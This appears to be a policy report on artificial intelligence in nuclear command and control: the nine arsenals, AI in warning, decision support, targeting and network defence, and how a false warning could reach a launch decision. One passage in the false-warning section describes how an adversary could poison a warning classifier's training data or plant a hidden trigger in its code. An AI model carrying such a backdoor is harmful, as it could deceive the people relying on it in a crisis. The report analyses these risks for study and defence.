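# Artificial intelligence, nuclear escalation, and talks with nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

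## Nuclear command and control, and which states have the weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs a system of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack, support the leader's decision and carry the order to those who would fire. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that artificial intelligence (AI) now contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. The extent of its role is harder to establish because all nine states keep these systems secret. The working assumption is that AI mostly does support jobs, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

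The American system is the one outsiders know best. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, puts it at more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, radios and telephone lines. The system was built in stages rather than designed as a whole. In 1957 the United States and Canada finished a chain of 57 radar stations across the Arctic to watch for Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union also had a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and the new radars could not detect it. The Air Force completed a set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and added warning satellites in the 1970s. The last large upgrade dates from the 1980s, and a replacement programme is late and over budget.

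### From sensor to order

Suppose an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) leaves a silo in Russia, headed for the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust within minutes. That signal disappears when the engines burn out, and ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the missile through the middle of its flight.

Officers then have to judge whether the attack is real. Russia and the United States both rely on dual phenomenology, which Kristensen and Korda explain as a requirement that two independent methods detect a launch before anyone authorises retaliation. A fault or unusual light that triggers a false alarm in an infrared sensor should not also trigger one in a radar. Officers also consider the context, since three missiles detected in peacetime are less plausible as an opening nuclear attack than three hundred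 detected during a war.

If they believe the warning, or cannot dismiss it, a command centre in the Pentagon connects the president with the defence secretary and senior commanders. The president hears what the sensors show, how long remains before impact, and which prepared options are available. Advisers may object, but under American practice none of them can veto the president's decision. The president then authenticates the order by reading out a code from a card, which an officer checks. This confirms the speaker's identity but does not test whether the order is sensible.

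The command centre turns the decision into a short coded message, called an emergency action message, and sends it by several routes at once to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Airborne command posts can send it if the headquarters on the ground are destroyed. The crews check the codes they receive against codes they already hold, and firing takes more than one person.

All of this has to happen during the missile's flight. The US Defense Department estimates that China's new warning satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. On a 30-minute flight, that would leave about 26 minutes for everything else, including the time crews need to launch their own missiles. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave much less. In some crises, however, a leader might have days or weeks to decide, notes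 Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

He also distinguishes command and control, which is the authority to decide, from NC3, which is the means of exercising it. Many sensors, networks and intelligence systems belong to neither but feed into both. This matters for AI because a leader's picture of an attack can depend on software that no one counts as part of the nuclear system.

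### Always and never

American planners hold NC3 to what they call the always/never requirement. Forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network. No weapon may ever be launched or detonated without such an order, whether by accident or by someone acting alone.

Most measures that guard against an unauthorised launch make an authorised one less reliable, and vice versa. Locks, codes and separate storage of warheads make an unauthorised launch harder, but they also make an authorised launch slower and easier for an enemy to prevent. Delegating authority to commanders, or keeping missiles ready to fire, has the reverse effect. States have balanced these risks differently. For decades China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda think it still keeps the vast majority that way. They estimate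 that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and the United Kingdom.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. It is the most acute case of the trade-off. Silos do not move and an enemy knows where they are, so a missile kept in one may be destroyed before it can be fired. Launch on warning therefore serves "always". But a leader must act on a report from machines, with no explosion to confirm it, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The rule about two kinds of sensor reduces the risk of launching on a false alarm but does not eliminate it.

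China may be moving towards the same posture. The US Defense Department has said since 2022 that China is adopting an "early warning counterstrike" strategy, with at least three warning satellites in orbit, but China has not confirmed this. In November 2025, China repeated its old promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If it launched in response to a false warning, it would break that promise while believing it was keeping it.

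### Stability and escalation

A state can escape some of this pressure if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The usual example is a missile submarine that an enemy cannot find. With a few of those at sea, a leader who receives an alarming report can wait to see whether any weapons land.

Most people also have second-strike forces in mind when they talk about strategic stability. In a 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI and escalation, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer define it in the usual way, as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to launch a first nuclear strike. Two rivals with hidden submarines are stable in this sense, since neither could disarm the other by attacking first. The definition is narrow because it covers only the incentive to strike first, so two states could meet it and still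 have many small wars and false alarms.

Escalation is the intensification or widening of a conflict, and it becomes nuclear escalation when the conflict ends in the use of nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer follow the literature in distinguishing three kinds.

- Deliberate escalation is intended, as when a state that is losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into stopping.
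- Inadvertent escalation comes from deliberate acts whose effect on the other side was not foreseen, as when one state bombs a radar to protect its aircraft and the other, which uses that radar to watch for nuclear missiles, concludes that a nuclear attack is about to begin.
- Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act, as when a faulty warning computer reports missiles that do not exist and a leader answers them.

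Some cases will not fit neatly into one category. A leader who orders a launch because of a false alarm acts deliberately, but the classification counts this as an accident because a mistake led to the order. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Better engineering can reduce accidents, but it does little to stop two governments from misreading each other when all their equipment is working properly. The remedy for that is more likely to be some kind of communication.

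### Kinds of software, and where the person stands

"AI" covers at least three kinds of software that would behave very differently in a warning centre. The oldest is fixed-rule automation, in which engineers specify in advance what the machine will do. For example, a rule might sound the alarm if a satellite and a radar both report a launch within a set number of seconds. People can read these rules and test them one by one, but the rules don't cover situations the engineers failed to anticipate.

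A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of using such a list. Its developers show it many examples, such as infrared images with and without a missile plume, and adjust it until it sorts them correctly. It then labels new images, usually with a score. Classifiers can find patterns that engineers could not have described, but their reliability depends on how closely a new case resembles the training examples. There are no recordings of a real nuclear attack to learn from, so developers have to use test launches and simulations.

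Language models are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. An analyst might ask one to summarise two hundred intelligence reports or to suggest what an adversary will do next. The output is open-ended, so there is no short list of possible answers to check, and a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. Developers also build language models into agents, which are programs that take a series of actions across computer systems with little supervision. Shanahan thinks it is highly likely that militaries will eventually use agents.

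Whatever the software, its designers have to decide what role a person plays. A human is "in the loop" when the machine cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, if a warning system registers a launch and waits for an officer to pass the alert on to missile crews, the officer is in the loop. If it alerts the crews by itself unless the officer cancels within sixty seconds, the officer is on the loop. When the officer does nothing, perhaps out of confusion or because the line is dead, only the second system alerts the crews.

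In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No law binds governments to this, and they have not settled what it requires in practice. Even when a person approves a launch, that person may have seen only the information that software selected.

### The nine arsenals and the treaty

The estimates below, by Kristensen and Korda, are for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes usable warheads in storage, and the total inventory includes the stockpile plus retired warheads awaiting dismantling. "The five" are the states that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines as nuclear-weapon states, and "the four" are the other nuclear-armed states.

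| State | Group | First test | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The five | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | The five | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | The five | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | The five | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | The five | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | The four | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
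| Pakistan | The four | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | The four | None confirmed | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | The four | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The four states together hold about 510 warheads, roughly 4 per cent of the world's total. Their share of the danger could be larger, because a single warhead can destroy much of a city and two of the four, India and Pakistan, fought each other briefly in May 2025.

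Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated for 2026) gives the same totals, but much the same team produced both sets of estimates, so the agreement is not an independent check. For the United States, the team has official figures to work from, the latest for September 2023. For Israel, it starts from enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads and lowers the estimate to 90 based on the number of aircraft and missiles that could carry them and on American intelligence estimates. North Korea may have material for at least 90 warheads and has probably assembled about 60. The small deployed figures for China and India are the least certain. Secrecy is also growing. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that it would stop publishing its warhead numbers, and France followed in early 2026.

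The NPT separates the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from the other four nuclear-armed states by date. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. China met that condition a little over two years before the cutoff. India first tested a device in 1974, so it can never qualify under this definition, regardless of how large its arsenal grows or how carefully it manages it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Israel does not publicly acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons.

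The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a bargain in which other states forgo nuclear weapons while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament. That bargain is under strain. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, the third in a row to end that way.

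The NPT does not limit how many weapons the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises may hold. Separate treaties limited the two largest arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. The most recent, New START, was signed in 2010 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic (broadly, long-range) warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Its expiry on 5 February 2026 left neither country with a legally binding limit on deploying such weapons, and the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. No treaty had ever capped the other seven arsenals. When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but agreed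 no limits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

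## Where AI is used or proposed in nuclear command

Computers have helped with nuclear warning since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, starts the American history with SAGE, an air-defence network whose computers turned radar data into tracks of approaching aircraft. The missile-warning radars that followed automatically filtered their cluttered signals, which was too hard for operators to do unaided. By the 1970s, software was picking missile plumes out of the background in infrared satellite data. According to the technical primer *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), early warning still relies on rule-based software to identify launches. The prospect of adding trained classifiers and language models to these systems is new.

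AI systems could be used at several points between the sensors that detect an attack and the order to launch. Where they are used determines who can catch a mistake. A mechanic can check a prediction about an engine by opening the engine, but a president who receives a bad summary of an attack has only a few minutes and nothing to inspect.

### Strategic warning

Software searches for signs of a launch, such as a strong heat signature or an object on a ballistic path, in data from satellites, radars and the radar aircraft that fill gaps in coverage. The American system generates an alert automatically when the data cross a preset threshold and satisfy the rule about two kinds of sensor, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Officers in the command centres then compare the alert with other sources before passing it up the chain of command.

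A trained model could help classify sensor data, for example by telling a warhead from a decoy, or a missile plume from sunlight reflected off a cloud. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to separate missile trajectories from clutter. Software can also merge data from many sources. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. According to Mishra and Reiner, the data was previously kept in separate systems, and nobody at NORAD could see all of it together.

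Warning software can report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one, and a threshold that makes one error rarer usually makes the other more common. If a single model interprets and merges satellite heat readings and radar tracks, a flaw in that model could distort both, making the sensors appear to confirm each other. An officer who sees only the merged data might not notice the error.

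### Decision support

Decision-support software gathers, ranks or summarises information, or suggests options, for the person making the decision. It uses warning data, intelligence reports and data on the condition of the country's own forces to estimate where and when each incoming missile will land, assess whether the alert is genuine, and list possible responses. In the United States, the users are the officers and advisers on the emergency call and, through them, the president.

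Some nuclear command tasks are already automated. Saltini and colleagues list software that tracks the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone polling the units, and software that composes the coded launch message once a person has made the decision. Both tasks have right answers, since a missile is either ready or not, and staff can compare the message with the order.

Most of the proposed additions to nuclear command would produce output that is hard to check. Hays describes software that would work like a wargame in near real time, simulating an adversary's reaction to an American move and pointing out options the staff had overlooked. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments. Nobody can check a forecast of a foreign leader's reaction before acting on it, and exercises are a poor substitute for a record of real nuclear crises.

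A failure at this stage could be hard to see. The software might summarise 200 intelligence reports and leave out the one explaining that the adversary's bombers are on a scheduled exercise. Or it might rank a limited strike as the best option because it wrongly predicts that the other side will back down. In either case, the president would still make the decision, but based on misleading information. Hays also worries that predictive software could recommend a first strike before political leaders have had time to examine the idea. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes these errors more dangerous when time is short.

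### Adaptive targeting

Adaptive targeting means updating and re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives. Older nuclear planning relied on prepared strikes with fixed flight profiles. The US Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review listed "adaptive nuclear planning" among the five functions of NC3. According to Hays, adaptive targeting appeals to a president because it offers a wider choice of responses, including limited ones, when no prepared plan suits the crisis.

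The software would draw on a database of known targets and on fresh data from satellites, drones and, in one US Navy concept, undersea sensors. It would return a revised list of priorities and perhaps suggest which submarine or aircraft should cover a new target. Targeting officers would review and approve the changes. Shipboard networks can then automatically route the new data to the relevant systems. After a strike, software could compare new images with old ones, estimate the damage, and revise the list again.

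The software might mistake a decoy for a mobile missile launcher, or miss that a conventional air base also houses a nuclear command post, so that a strike meant to be limited looks to the adversary like an attempt to disarm it. Officers are supposed to catch such errors, but if the list changes every few minutes, they may approve the latest change without looking at the target again. Automatic transfer prevents copying mistakes, but it also removes a chance for a person to notice something odd.

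Saltini and colleagues treat targeting as a secondary use of AI, behind warning and decision support, and cite Ukraine and Israel as places where AI-assisted targeting is already in use. Those wars are a limited guide to nuclear targeting because armies there carry out many conventional strikes and can learn from the results, while nuclear planners have no comparable experience.

### Communications and cyber defence

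The network that carries a launch order includes satellites, radios, aircraft and very-low-frequency transmitters that can reach submerged submarines. Defensive software monitors the traffic and the quality of each link for signs of jamming or intrusion. It can warn an operator, and could also isolate a compromised computer or reroute messages by itself. As an example, Hays cites work by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop autonomous agents that defend military networks.

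The argument for letting software act without prior approval depends more on speed in network defense than in the other functions. An intruder's program can move through a network faster than people can discuss it, so the operator would probably supervise the software and intervene if necessary, rather than approve each action beforehand.

Blocking a genuine order as a suspected intrusion would undermine the "always" half of the always/never requirement, while letting forged traffic through would weaken the "never" half, although missile crews would still check the codes. Wrongly blocked orders are a particular problem for submarines because the fixed transmitters that reach them send messages only one way. A crew that hears nothing cannot use that link to ask whether the cause is a fault, an attack or a mistake by the software. An adversary might also corrupt the defensive software's training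 data so that it fails to detect a particular kind of intrusion.

Most American nuclear weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming without the right code. Hays thinks AI might help spot anomalies in how people and machines use these locks. But engineers designed the locks partly to slow the process and give people a last chance to intervene, and software built for speed could shorten that delay.

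### Maintenance and training

AI maintenance programs use equipment records, sensor readings and inspection images to estimate which part will fail and when, and a repair crew acts on the estimate. A bad estimate may leave a radar out of service or ground a bomber that was fit to fly, but the crew can inspect the part and commanders usually have other equipment to use. An error could do more harm if one program schedules repairs for a whole fleet, because it could affect many machines at once.

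Mishra and Reiner also list operator training among the present uses of AI. A training program could generate new crises from past exercises, or play the adversary, while officers practise their responses. If the simulated adversary behaves unrealistically, the officers may learn the wrong lessons, and nobody may find out until a real crisis. Engineers also have to keep simulated attacks off live displays. In 1979 a training tape caused a false warning of a Soviet attack at NORAD.

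### What is known about the United States

American officials have become much more open about wanting AI in NC3. Mishra and Reiner note that the Defense Department did not mention AI directly in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. He also said the command needed more data scientists and saw opportunities to move "toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests much of the work still lay ahead.

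Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In its defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Saalman's survey for SIPRI, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), notes that the Trump administration issued no nuclear posture review in 2025. The administration has therefore not renewed the 2022 version of the human-in-the-loop promise in a new review, but it has not explicitly overturned the promise either.

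Air Force and industry material gives more detail about equipment, and most of the uses Saalman finds in it have little to do with launch decisions. Drones collect images of the B-52 bomber's surface so that mechanics can find damage, and software analyses data to help plan its missions. In 2023 the Air Force announced plans to fit B-52s with pods carrying AI-driven sensors. Saalman also reads Air Force material as identifying potential uses of AI in communications terminals and in the conferencing system that connects the president with commanders, but this does not show that AI is deployed in either. She found no explicit mention of AI in the Trident II submarine missile, and the Minuteman III land-based missile does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. She can only infer that the B-2 bomber has tools similar to the B-52's, based on their similar needs.

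Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already entering NC3. They may be right, but the public evidence is weak. They cite, among other evidence, partnerships with the national laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. OpenAI has made its models available to researchers there, and Anthropic has worked with the government in secret to assess the nuclear risks of its own models. These arrangements show official interest, but the laboratories do not operate the warning or launch networks. Saltini and colleagues also predict that the next version of a Navy data link will include AI, although they acknowledge that its manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI in its description of the system.

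More recently, in a June 2026 interview with the website War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity was continuing. This is compatible with Cotton's testimony, since the Pentagon could intend to put AI into its next nuclear command system while focusing mostly on other uses now.

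The conventional work could still affect nuclear decisions, since most American NC3 systems also serve conventional missions. Hays describes a conventional Pentagon programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, using AI to combine the data. He considers its tools directly relevant to modernising NC3. AI could therefore enter systems close to nuclear command without anyone deciding to put it there.

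### What is known about China

Chinese officials say much less about AI in nuclear command. In a white paper of November 2025, the government described efforts to improve strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but did not explain AI's role in them. It also called for human control over "relevant weapons systems", a vaguer commitment than Xi's agreement with Biden a year earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman takes the change as a sign that China's position remains ambiguous.

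Technical, media and procurement sources show a military that is buying and testing a great deal of AI:

- A state missile manufacturer began work in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning, a form of machine learning, and on combining data from several radars.
- In 2020 the armed forces' Strategic Support Force reportedly ordered an AI platform for the early warning of cyber threats, and researchers from the force later tested a military AI system with commercial language models.
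- Researchers at an air force academy have reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets.
- In 2022 China equipped a commercial satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision.

All of these could be useful in nuclear warning or targeting, but none shows that the software is part of China's nuclear command system. The "early warning" in the 2020 contract refers to cyber attacks, not missiles.

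Claims about AI in Chinese nuclear weapons are mostly inferences. In her summary, Saalman lists the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear warhead, among the systems into which China has integrated AI functions. She is more cautious in her fuller discussion, where she writes that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. She also writes that two bombers "may" have AI decision aids, and that China's submarine-launched missiles do not feature in the Chinese discussion of AI.

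Saltini and colleagues also suggest that China may adopt AI faster because it has a simpler command system and fewer Cold War machines to retrofit. These differences would make new software easier to install, but they are not evidence that China has installed it.

### Russia, France and the United Kingdom

Public evidence for these three states is much weaker, and little of it concerns command. Russia, like the United States, has a very large system that dates from the Cold War, so its engineers face a similar task in updating it. It is unclear how far they have used AI to do so. The best-known example of Russian automation, the retaliation system called Perimeter, is a Soviet design and provides little evidence about current AI.

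Saalman mentions that France has upgraded its Mirage jets with AI for targeting and reconnaissance. She also describes an accelerator, made by the French company Thales and fitted to the Rafale fighters that India bought, that processes airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Some of France's own Rafales have a nuclear role and may carry similar equipment. Even if they do, this equipment is not evidence of how the French president would receive a warning or give an order.

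British practice is no clearer. The public does know that the prime minister writes letters telling submarine captains what to do if they lose all communications, a procedure that needs no software. The lack of evidence in all three countries could reflect secrecy as easily as restraint.

### The case for integration

Supporters of AI in NC3 first point out that officers have a lot of data to assess and little time to do it. If software can sort sensor data faster and more accurately, officers can confirm or dismiss a warning sooner. On a 30-minute missile flight, cutting that step from eight minutes to four would give the president four more minutes. Hays thinks clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more people, possibly including an adviser who doubts the warning.

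Cotton argues on more military grounds that AI could help combine nuclear and conventional forces more effectively and share information with allies, which would strengthen deterrence. Supporters also have a practical argument, because the American system is old and the Pentagon has to replace much of the equipment anyway.

Researchers at Tsinghua University also saw benefits in AI. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarises, they argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rival states do not trust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. But they warned that it could also help one side find the other's mobile missiles, which would weaken the other side's ability to retaliate and increase the pressure to strike first.

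Few supporters of AI in nuclear command want it to make the launch decision. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued in August 2026 for using AI to understand escalation but not to replace people in launch decisions. Most analysts, according to Hays, would also limit AI to supporting roles. It is harder to agree on how much influence the supporting software should have, because its analysis of escalation could affect the decision even if people make it.

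The time that faster software saves could go to the president, as Hays hopes, or commanders could come to expect quicker decisions and shorten the whole process. He therefore recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. He compares the danger to the 1988 case in which the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, after what he describes as a similar shortening of the time to deliberate.

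The benefits of AI are easiest to test in maintenance and network defence. Mechanics can check whether a part failed when the software predicted, and engineers can attack their own networks in an exercise to see how the defences respond. No similar test exists for software that predicts what a foreign leader will do in a nuclear crisis.

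## How a false warning could lead to a launch decision

In a hypothetical American warning system, trained classifiers have replaced today's fixed rules. Sunlight glints off high cloud above a Russian missile field, and a satellite records five bright points. The classifier labels them as missile plumes. Because of that label, a second program, which merges satellite and radar data, matches the five supposed missiles to faint radar echoes that it would normally discard. A language model summarizes the result in two sentences. No equipment has broken down, so no fault light comes on. The officer who reads the summary has seen the system get hundreds of alerts right and has a minute or two to decide whether to pass this one on.

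### Why the error looks convincing

Training data drawn from test launches and simulations may contain little that resembles a real attack. Most test launches involve one or a few missiles leaving known sites in peacetime, and simulations reflect what their designers expect an attack to look like. Developers also have few examples of the unusual natural events and equipment faults that resemble an attack. Even thousands of training images of sunlit cloud might not include the arrangement that a model later mistakes for an attack.

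Thirty nuclear and AI specialists at a February 2025 workshop concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, data on real events are scarce and people cannot easily check the output, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They put early warning among the lower-risk uses, but they were considering the rule-based software that currently merges early-warning data. They were more worried about generative AI, which produces new text or images.

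A classifier can give a wrong label a high score. It can only assign labels its developers gave it, so if none of them is "strange reflection", it assigns the closest one. The score measures how closely the image resembles the missile plumes in the training examples. An officer who sees "97 per cent" on a screen could easily mistake it for the probability that Russia has launched a missile, which is usually much lower.

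An enemy could also plant the error in advance through data poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into a model's training data, such as images of a harmless glint labelled "missile". The model may then pass ordinary tests and fail only when it encounters the pattern the attacker chose. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that tampered code can hide a similar trigger, and that attackers can mislead a model already in use by feeding it specially designed inputs. A nuclear-armed state has little reason to fake an attack on its rival, because the rival might fire back, and more reason to make the rival's sensors miss a real one. A deliberate false warning would make more sense for a third party that wanted the other two to fight. However, tampering meant to blind a warning system could also cause false alarms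 by accident.

Doubts can disappear as the report moves up the chain of command. The satellite analyst may know that the light was poor and that nobody would have noticed the radar echoes without the satellite alert. The summary for the president may give only the number of missiles, their likely targets and the words "two sensors confirm". In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) points out that software may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. Its assessment could influence leaders without mentioning these gaps. People also drop caveats when they brief a superior, but a president can ask a human adviser how sure the analysts were. Shanahan worries that leaders may not even know AI contributed to what they are hearing, and he wants American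 officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

An officer who doubts the alert will want to know what caused it. If the system uses a fixed rule, the officer can look up the answer. A trained model computes its output from a very large number of numerical weights and contains no list of reasons. Software can generate an explanation afterwards, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its result, and it could even do harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which simplistic and mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. This opacity also helps attackers, because engineers who cannot see why a model behaves as it does may not notice tampering.

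### The minutes available

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, and flights between India and Pakistan could be even shorter. The exact launch procedures are secret, so the times in this example are illustrative. Suppose officers need five minutes to detect and assess the attack and another five to connect and brief the president. If it takes ten more minutes to send the order and get the missiles out of their silos before impact, a 30-minute flight leaves the president ten minutes to decide.

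Those steps alone take longer than a 15-minute missile flight. Commanders would have to skip some of them or risk losing the missiles in the silos. Outside estimates of the president's time to decide in an ICBM attack are usually around ten minutes or less, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six.

Waiting for a second sensor uses up some of this time, because a ground radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon, several minutes after the satellite alert. Officers who insist on both kinds of evidence get a more reliable warning but have less time to decide, and they would have little time left to examine the software. Shanahan warns that leaders under such pressure might have no chance to ask what part AI played in the advice they receive.

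This deadline applies only to launch on warning, since a president who relied on submarines for retaliation could wait.

### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why most alarms from an accurate sensor can be false. The following numbers are illustrative, because the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose that before any alarm the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks. When there is no attack, it gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000.

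The chance of an attack, given an alarm, is the probability of a true alarm divided by the probability of any alarm:

(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent.

In ten million such situations, there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and also give about 10,000 false alarms. Roughly ten of every eleven alarms would therefore be false, and a leader who launched on a single alarm would usually start a nuclear war by mistake.

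If a second sensor were added with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, both would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but they would give a false alarm together only about ten times. When both sound, the chance of an attack is about 99 per cent. This is the mathematical reason for the rule about two kinds of sensor.

The result depends heavily on the sensors being independent. Suppose both send their data through the same model, and the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms. The two would then agree on about 5,000 false alarms and the same 980 real attacks, so when both sound, the chance of an attack is only about 16 per cent. An independent second alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, because it is 990 times as likely in an attack as without one, while a second alarm from the shared model only about doubles them. An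 officer who sees two alarms cannot tell whether they are independent without knowing how the software works.

The officers' initial estimate of the chance of an attack matters just as much. If a crisis has already led them to put it at 1 in 100, the same alarms are far more persuasive.

| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 10,000 before the alarm | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100 before the alarm |
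|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 91% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two alarms, half of false alarms shared | 16% | 95% |

The officers may be right to raise their estimate of the chance of an attack in a crisis, but a nervous guess of 1 in 100 would make a single false alarm look almost like proof. The sensor's false-alarm rate could also rise in a crisis, when there are more aircraft, jamming and unusual activity.

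Bayes' rule also explains the problem with the classifier's score of 97 per cent. Developers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, since it would learn little about launches from data that contained almost none. Its score may then be accurate if half of all suspicious images show a launch. If only 1 in 10,000 does, the chance that the same image shows a launch is about 0.3 per cent. Engineers can correct the score, but only if they know how often real launches occur among the images the system will see.

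### Four false alarms and what stopped them

On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon. NORAD's computers reportedly treated the echoes as a missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, because their designers had not allowed for signals returning from so far away. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

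In the training-tape incident of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the warning sites directly, learned that no satellite or radar had detected a missile, and ended the alert within minutes.

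On 3 June 1980, a cheap computer chip failed in a communications device that sent routine messages to the command posts. These messages included the number of missiles detected, normally all zeros, and the faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, the screens at different command posts showed different numbers, and the sensors themselves showed no missiles.

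On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also had doubts about the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars did not confirm the launches. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. Sunlight reflecting off high cloud had caused the false alarm.

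In each case, somebody had evidence from outside the faulty part of the system, sometimes just a phone call to a radar station or a newspaper report about Khrushchev's travels. Software that merges all the data before anyone sees them could leave people without that evidence unless its designers keep the separate readings available.

We cannot use four false alarms that people caught to estimate how often people would catch future ones. Petrov's case is especially hard to generalise from, because he was suspicious of an immature system. A more reliable system would give fewer false alarms, but the officer on duty would have less reason to doubt each one.

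### Could AI catch the errors?

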